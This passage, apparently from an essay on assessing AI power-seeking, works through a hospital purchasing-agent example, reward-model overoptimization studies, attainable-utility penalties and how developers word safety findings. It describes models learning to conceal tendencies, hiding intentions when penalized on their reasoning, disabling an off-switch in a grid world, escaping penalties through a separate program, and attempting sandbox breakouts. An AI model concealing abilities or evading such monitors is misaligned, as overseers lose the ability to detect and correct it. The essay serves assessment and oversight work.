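| Concealed tendency | 20 | 40 |
| Measured rate | 8% | 0% |
| True rate | 10% | 4% |
| Share of real cases that the measure detects | 80% | 0% |
| Chance that a variant with a clean result has the tendency | 2.2% | 4% |

Training cut the true rate by more than half, but the measure now detects none of the remaining cases, so a clean result is weaker evidence than before. A developer who wants to release one variant would do better to discard the 80 open cases and choose from the other 920, of which only 2.2 percent have the tendency. A developer with a single model that took months to train may not have that option.

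The result depends mostly on how many of the open cases the training cures. If it cured 40 and taught the other 40 to conceal the tendency, the true rate would be 6 percent. If it cured none, the true rate would stay at 10 percent while the measured rate fell to zero. The 4 percent figure would be lower if the training also cured some of the 20 variants that concealed the tendency from the start, and higher if it gave the tendency to some of the 900 harmless variants. More than 60 such new cases would raise the true rate above the original 10 percent.

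The harm from each case matters too. Suppose an open case does 1 unit of harm before somebody stops it and a concealed one does h units. Total harm is 80 + 20h before training and 40h afterward, so training increases the total if a concealed case does more than four times as much harm as an open one. The hospital could raise h if it takes the zero as a reason to let the agent place orders without the manager's approval, because each concealed case could then do more damage.

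### How far people can push an imperfect score

Research on reward models has measured what happens as optimization gets stronger. In the main early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more human judgments of language model answers than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As the optimization continued, the score from the larger reward model, which they treated as the truth, first rose and then fell.

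This happened both when they trained on the score and when they simply generated n answers and picked the one with the highest score. For picking the best of n, they found

true gain = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence d² measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Picking the best of 10 gives a divergence of 1.4, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. If the gain peaked at the best of 10, picking the best of 1,000 would give a slightly lower true score than picking an answer at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

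Better reward models could withstand more optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did almost no better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons did. Larger language models didn't exploit the score any more than smaller ones. This is only partly reassuring, because Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable of adversarial strategies and warned that the results might not hold for models that are.

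They didn't find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Allowing more divergence than the data can support gains nothing and risks making the true result worse. The data help slowly: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41 percent. Using a model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that the rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

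Neither study measured power, but if a power measure behaves similarly, a developer who has checked it against a few dozen known cases can safely optimize against it only lightly.

### A penalty on gaining ability

Some researchers have put a measure of ability directly into an AI system's objective. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their method attainable utility preservation. They wanted to limit the damage an agent could do if its designers had specified its goal badly. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing:

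penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for its actual task, the scale is the sum of the values for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

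Suppose the purchasing agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 0.5 if it does nothing. Using the forgotten login would raise their values to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The penalty is the sum of these increases, 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, which is divided by a scale of 1.5 and multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the deduction is about 0.45. An agent that could earn only 0.3 for its task by using the login would therefore not use it.

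The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In a small simulated grid world, an agent using the full method left the off-switch alone, while an agent penalized only for losses disabled it. The agent using the full method also got the best outcome in four other tests, including one that required reaching a goal without bumping into a person.

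Other versions show how much the agent's behavior depends on the comparison used to calculate the penalty. One version compared each state with a world in which the agent had never acted. The agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase's survival kept adding to the penalty. Under a simpler version that looked only one step ahead, the agent disabled its off-switch, since shutdown was still two steps away. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on. At their default settings, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1 when the agent looks one step ahead, but 250 when it compares itself with an agent that has already shut down.

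Critics later described a larger loophole. The penalty adds up what the agent itself could do, so it can miss power held by something the agent has built. If the purchasing agent sets up a separate ordering program that doesn't take instructions from it, the program may be able to order anything while the agent's own abilities hardly change. The agent can then remain inactive, which never incurs a penalty in the standard version. It must give up control of the program, because otherwise the program's abilities would count as its own.

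One repair is to add the program's abilities to the total, but that requires defining what counts as another agent and what it could have done. Another is to count what anybody could achieve, which would give the agent a reason to stop the manager from becoming more capable, since her progress would raise its penalty. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted partly fixes the problem, but it mostly fails to stop an agent from gaining power through a program it doesn't control.

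The objection is based on mathematics and imaginary grid worlds, and a defender of the penalty has replied that simple measures of this kind have worked in more complex environments. The objection is still a good reason for an assessor to check not only the agent's own permissions but also the programs it has started and the accounts it has opened for others to use.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the penalty to other scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, so no one has to guess how cautious the agent should be. This gives statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting λ probably can't do much about power the score doesn't cover, because a larger λ multiplies a penalty that is still near zero.

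### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer can protect a measure by never training on it. Suppose the developer of the 1,000 variants has a second test that catches every open case and half of the concealed ones. It finds 90 cases before training and 20 afterward, when the first measure wrongly finds none. If the developer then trains on the second test as well, and again cures three cases for each one that learns to conceal, it will cure 15 of the 20 and teach 5 to pass both tests. The true rate falls from 4 to 2.5 percent, and neither test can detect the 25 remaining cases.

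Developers can make a test less reliable without training on it. If they run the training ten times with different settings and keep the run that scores best on the test, that score will tend to be too good. An assessor should therefore ask whether the test's scores went into training, how often the developer looked at the test, and what it changed afterward.

Monitors use the visible reasoning of language models to detect misbehavior, so it is an important measure to protect. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. The company's policy is therefore not to show that reasoning to the automated graders that determine rewards in training.

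OpenAI later discovered that, despite the policy, graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in monitors' ability to use the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the visible reasoning.) The episode suggests that limited training pressure on a measure need not ruin it. It is weaker evidence about sustained pressure, and OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less useful.

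A hospital is unlikely to find such a mistake in a vendor's training records, so it should keep its own test that the vendor has never seen. Large developers can assign training and checking to different staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, the guidelines require someone else on the staff to write a report looking for flaws in the safety argument. They also call for tracking whether models recognize tests and change their behavior in response. The dissenting report seems especially useful, because a team that wants its run to continue has an incentive to rely on the measures its model passes.

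Regularly replacing a measure is another way to limit the damage. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training a new reward model on fresh judgments k times during the same total amount of optimization. Under their assumptions, the final true score rises by βd log k, so going from two rounds to four adds as much as going from one to two. In this calculation, retraining doesn't remove the effect of ordinary noise. The calculation also assumes that the fresh judgments are sound, but judges who can't recognize concealed power will pass the same blind spot on to each new measure.

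### Using measures that fail in different ways

An agent that has learned to get past one measure may still fail another. Aouad and colleagues mention earlier research in which combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously where a reward model is uncertain, reduced the harm from overoptimization. For a power measure, the cautious choice is to act on the most worrying reading rather than the average. If an agent scores 1, 2 and 9 for power on three ten-point scales, the average is 4, and a vendor could lower it further by working on the two easy scales. The highest reading stays at 9 until the vendor lowers the third score.

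Taking the highest reading doesn't help when every measure has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues note that reward models can be substantially correlated with one another. The hospital's override rate and approval rate come from the same log, so an agent that distorts the log will distort both. An inventory of accounts and a month with an on-call buyer have less in common, because the first could find an unused login and the second could reveal objections the manager has kept to herself. The hospital can check how far two measures overlap by hiding known faults in test copies of the agent and counting how many both measures miss. If each measure misses 20 of 50 faults, both would miss about 8 if they were independent. If both miss 19, the second measure catches only one fault that the first missed.

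OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safeguards, with four layers of protection so that the company depends less on any one. It says the attack on Hugging Face showed why a developer shouldn't rely only on isolating a capable model from other systems to contain it. OpenAI also tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. These tests are sensible, but if a good result becomes a condition for release, the company will also be selecting models by that result and will need other evidence that the monitors still work.

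### Measuring what people can still do

The measures of human power described earlier avoid part of the problem with separate programs, because they fall when a person loses an option, no matter who took it away. If the manager can no longer order from a certain supplier, her score falls whether the purchasing agent, a program it built or its vendor is responsible.

A count of the manager's options is easy to inflate once it becomes a target. An agent could replace her choice of nine suppliers with a choice of fifty nearly identical gloves, which would raise her score from 3.2 to 5.6 bits without giving her any choice she cares about. Vendors could also promise her alternatives that don't work when she needs them. The assessor can make this harder by testing the options. On randomly chosen days, the manager picks a supplier at random and tries to get an order delivered without the agent's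 help. If 18 of 20 attempts succeeded last year and only 9 of 20 succeed this year, she has lost real control, even if the official list of suppliers has grown.

Such trials need to be unannounced, because a vendor that knew the dates could make sure those orders arrived. They can also miss unused power, because a program that could block the manager's orders but never has would still let all 20 deliveries arrive on time.

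## Combining the readings and wording the finding

No measure covers every form of power, so an assessor needs several that miss different things. In the table below, "partly" means that a measure detects some cases but can't rule out the rest:

| Measure | Exercised power | Anticipated reaction | Agenda control | Unused ability nobody has hidden | Concealed power | What it can misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
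| Dahl's comparison of outcomes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Good prediction as influence |
| Count of flagged acts | Partly | No | No | No | No | Confusion as power-seeking |
| Approval rate | No | No | No | No | No | Fear or inattention as agreement |
| Working fallback | No | Yes | No | No | No | Closer reading as lost fear |
| Independent options | No | No | Yes | No | No | A short list as a biased one |
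| Removing the agent at random | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Shortages as suppressed wishes |
| Inventory of resources | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | A dead permission as power |
| Calculation of reachable outcomes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Skills the agent lacks as power |
| Ability test with extra training | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | A newly taught skill as a hidden one |

Only the last three measures can detect unused or concealed abilities, but they can't show whether anyone is already deferring to the agent.

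### An assessment with invented results

Suppose the hospital runs five tests on the purchasing agent, with these invented results:

- A judge flags no power-seeking actions in 400 tasks.
- The manager's approval rate falls from 98 to 80 percent during a month with a buyer on call.
- When independent buyers add options to 100 orders, the manager chooses the agent's option in 60.
- An inventory finds one permission the agent has never used, which lets it pay invoices.
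- A test for a hidden ability to get false invoices past the finance system comes back clean, but nobody knows how often the test would catch such an ability.

The 400 clean tasks suggest that the agent seldom seeks extra access in work of that kind. If the tasks are independent, its true rate is probably below 0.75 percent by the rule of three. However, the judge may have overlooked some cases, or the agent may have behaved well because it recognized the test. The hospital can check the judge by including transcripts with known violations among those it reviews, and check the agent by applying the same judge to its ordinary work. Even a true rate of zero would cover only the kinds of act the judge looks for, which don't include drafting an order for the wrong gloves.

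The fall in approvals is more worrying. A month has about 83 drafts, so the manager rejected about 17 instead of the usual 2. With so few drafts, the underlying rejection rate could be from about 13 to 30 percent. She may previously have been holding back objections to avoid delays. But the buyer's presence may also have led her to read more carefully and notice faults she would normally miss.

To separate these explanations, the assessor can plant orders with errors so dangerous, such as the wrong drug, that she would reject them whatever the delay, and make sure none of these orders can go out. If she catches 9 out of 10 both in an ordinary month and in a month with the buyer, her reading probably didn't change much. If she catches only 3 in the ordinary month and 9 with the buyer, her reading did change. The hospital could also try a month without the buyer in which she has to write down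 each product and price before signing. If her rejections still rise to 20 percent, closer reading is enough to explain the change. In either case, the 98 percent exaggerated her control, but a manager who fears delays needs a permanent fallback, while one who can't keep up needs fewer drafts or more time.

In the options test, the manager saw the agent's suggestion alongside four from independent buyers, without knowing who had suggested what. If all five had appealed to her equally, she would have picked the agent's about 20 times in 100. She picked it 60 times, which suggests the agent knows her needs fairly well. In the other 40 orders, she preferred a product that the agent's single draft would not have shown her.

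A good buyer limited to one suggestion would also miss some of the manager's favorites. The assessor can repeat the test with a buyer's suggestion in place of the agent's. If the manager picks it 60 times too, the hospital's practice of showing her one option explains the whole gap. If she picks it 85 times, the agent's choice of product accounts for about 25 orders in 100.

The manager would reject 20 drafts in 100 if objecting were easy, and would replace 40 if she could see other options. If she would replace every draft she rejects, the combined total is 40. If she rejects drafts for unrelated reasons, such as wrong quantities, the total could be as high as 60. She already sends back 2, so 38 to 58 orders in 100 go out as drafted although she would have changed them under better conditions. Running both tests on the same orders would narrow this range. Part of the influence over these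 orders may belong to whoever decided that she would see one draft at a time and wait two days for another.

The payment permission is latent power if it works. It may have expired, or the bank may require a second signature. To test it, the assessor can use the agent's account to send one dollar to another account the hospital owns while the finance office watches. The assessor should also find out how far back the payment records go, because "never used" may mean only that nobody used it in the past 90 days.

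The clean result on the ability test adds little evidence while the test's detection rate is unknown. If the assessor began with a 10 percent probability of concealment, that probability may now be 4.5 percent or still close to 10. Running the test on copies of the agent trained to hide the ability would give a better estimate of the detection rate. The 400 tasks don't provide independent support, since an agent that recognizes tests could pass both the tasks and the ability test.

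The hospital can revoke a permission the agent doesn't need without waiting for that estimate. OpenAI took a similar step after the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays in place even when nobody is using it.

### Four claims that sound alike

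A vendor could summarize these results as "no evidence that the agent has power over purchasing". Readers might take that to mean any of four things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The hospital's results |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exercised no power | A complete record and a comparison showing that orders would have been the same without the agent | Doubtful, because orders change when other options are in view |
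| The assessor found no power | A description of the search and how often each test catches a known case | True for hidden abilities, false for the payment permission |
| The agent holds no power | A checked inventory, a calculation of what the agent could do, and ability tests with known detection rates | False if the payment permission works |
| The hospital could take back any power the agent holds | Drills in which staff revoke access and work without the agent, with the time and cost recorded | Mostly untested |

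A claim to have found nothing means little without a description of the search, because an assessor who hardly looked could truthfully say the same. Useful systems almost always hold some power, so a more realistic finding states a testable limit, such as "the agent cannot commit more than $500 without a second signature".

The ability to take power back may matter most to the hospital, and it can have that ability even if the agent holds a lot of power now. But that depends on how quickly the hospital can act. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, these steps could take an hour. That may be soon enough to stop a training run, but an agent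 could make hundreds of payments in that time, and revoking its access afterward wouldn't bring the money back.

The hospital's finding could read: "As currently set up, the agent determines an estimated 38 to 58 of every 100 orders that the manager would change if objecting were easy and she saw other options. It also has an unused payment permission, which we have not yet tested. In 400 tasks, we saw no attempts to gain access. A test for hidden invoice skills found none, but we do not know the test's detection rate. This finding no longer applies if the model, its permissions or the manager changes."

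### Who should have to prove it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. One way to do this is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It makes sense to put this burden on the vendor, who has the training records, can make test copies and earns money from the sale.

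The harm that each possible mistake could do also favors precaution. If missing a dangerous ability would harm the hospital 50 times as much as restricting a harmless agent, restriction has the lower expected harm whenever the probability that the agent has the ability is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Even the lower estimate of 4.5 percent is above that threshold.

Under this arrangement, a skeptic doesn't have to prove that a system is dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it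 used smaller runs to gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

Precaution goes wrong when nothing could satisfy the skeptic. Someone may treat a failed test as proof of hidden power and a passed test as proof that the agent hides it well. Probability theory rules this out, because the probability before a test must equal the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is:

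P(hiding) = P(alarm) × P(hiding | alarm) + P(clean) × P(hiding | clean)

If an alarm would make the hospital more suspicious, a clean result has to make it at least slightly less suspicious. With the earlier test that catches 60 percent of concealers, the probability of concealment rises from 10 percent to 57 percent after an alarm and falls to 4.5 percent after a clean result. The average of those two results, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the original 10 percent.

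The hospital should therefore say in advance what evidence would persuade it to lift a restriction. For example, it might restore a permission if its test catches 18 of 20 agents trained to conceal their power and its own agent then passes. Anyone who still objects should name a specific way the agent could have evaded the test. Restrictions can also do harm, since a hospital that waits for certainty before letting the agent order blood thinners may run out of the drugs.

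A reassuring conclusion can be just as hard to refute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator thezvi asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind about whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had reached the company's next threshold for cyber risk. thezvi also argues that the model had already reached a different threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of the company's AI research. Anthropic said it had not. The estimated speedup was a factor of 1.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits gave 2 or more. These figures make Anthropic's conclusion a reasonable best guess, but they don't rule out a factor of 2. Soon afterward, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

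### How regulators and developers word their findings

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led its drafting. The drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who sign must always assess four risks, including loss of control. They estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. They do this for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

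None of the four claims appears in the code. It requires developers to judge that the risk is acceptable, which they could do even for a model that holds considerable power, if people could reliably take that power back. Most of the burden of proof falls on developers because, as the law firm BCLP notes, they must report their analysis to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from Wikipedia, describes an exemption from outside evaluation for developers who can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Such comparisons save work, but they carry over anything the earlier assessment missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk.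 Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk as low rather than very low, because the company had become less certain after unfavorable disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes several kinds of claim. It reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, which means only that testers found none. Its statement that the model remains far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers is stronger, because it puts a limit on an ability the model holds. The card concludes overall that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, a mismatch between a model's goals and its developer's intentions, is low, but this doesn't mean that the model holds little power. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026)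 says that the model is much less likely than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries. This compares its conduct with that of other models, so it doesn't mean that the model exercised no power.

The verdict relies on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which separates the claims better. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a qualified version of the claim that they hold no hidden power. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. It comes closest to the claim that people could take power back when it says safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. For unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, where the developer would have the least warning, it says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent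 such harm.

Finding nothing also becomes less reassuring as models' capabilities exceed what the tests can measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

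OpenAI's September proposal on safety cases contains none of the four claims either, since it describes the evidence a developer should have before training continues. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

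The November post also makes a limited claim about power. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what its models can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Failed attempts are evidence that a model has little power over outside systems in that setting, even if it has the skills to attack them. Released models work in less restricted settings, and a hospital might let one make payments, which it could never do during training. The hospital would then need its own inventory, regardless of what the developer had shown about the training environment.
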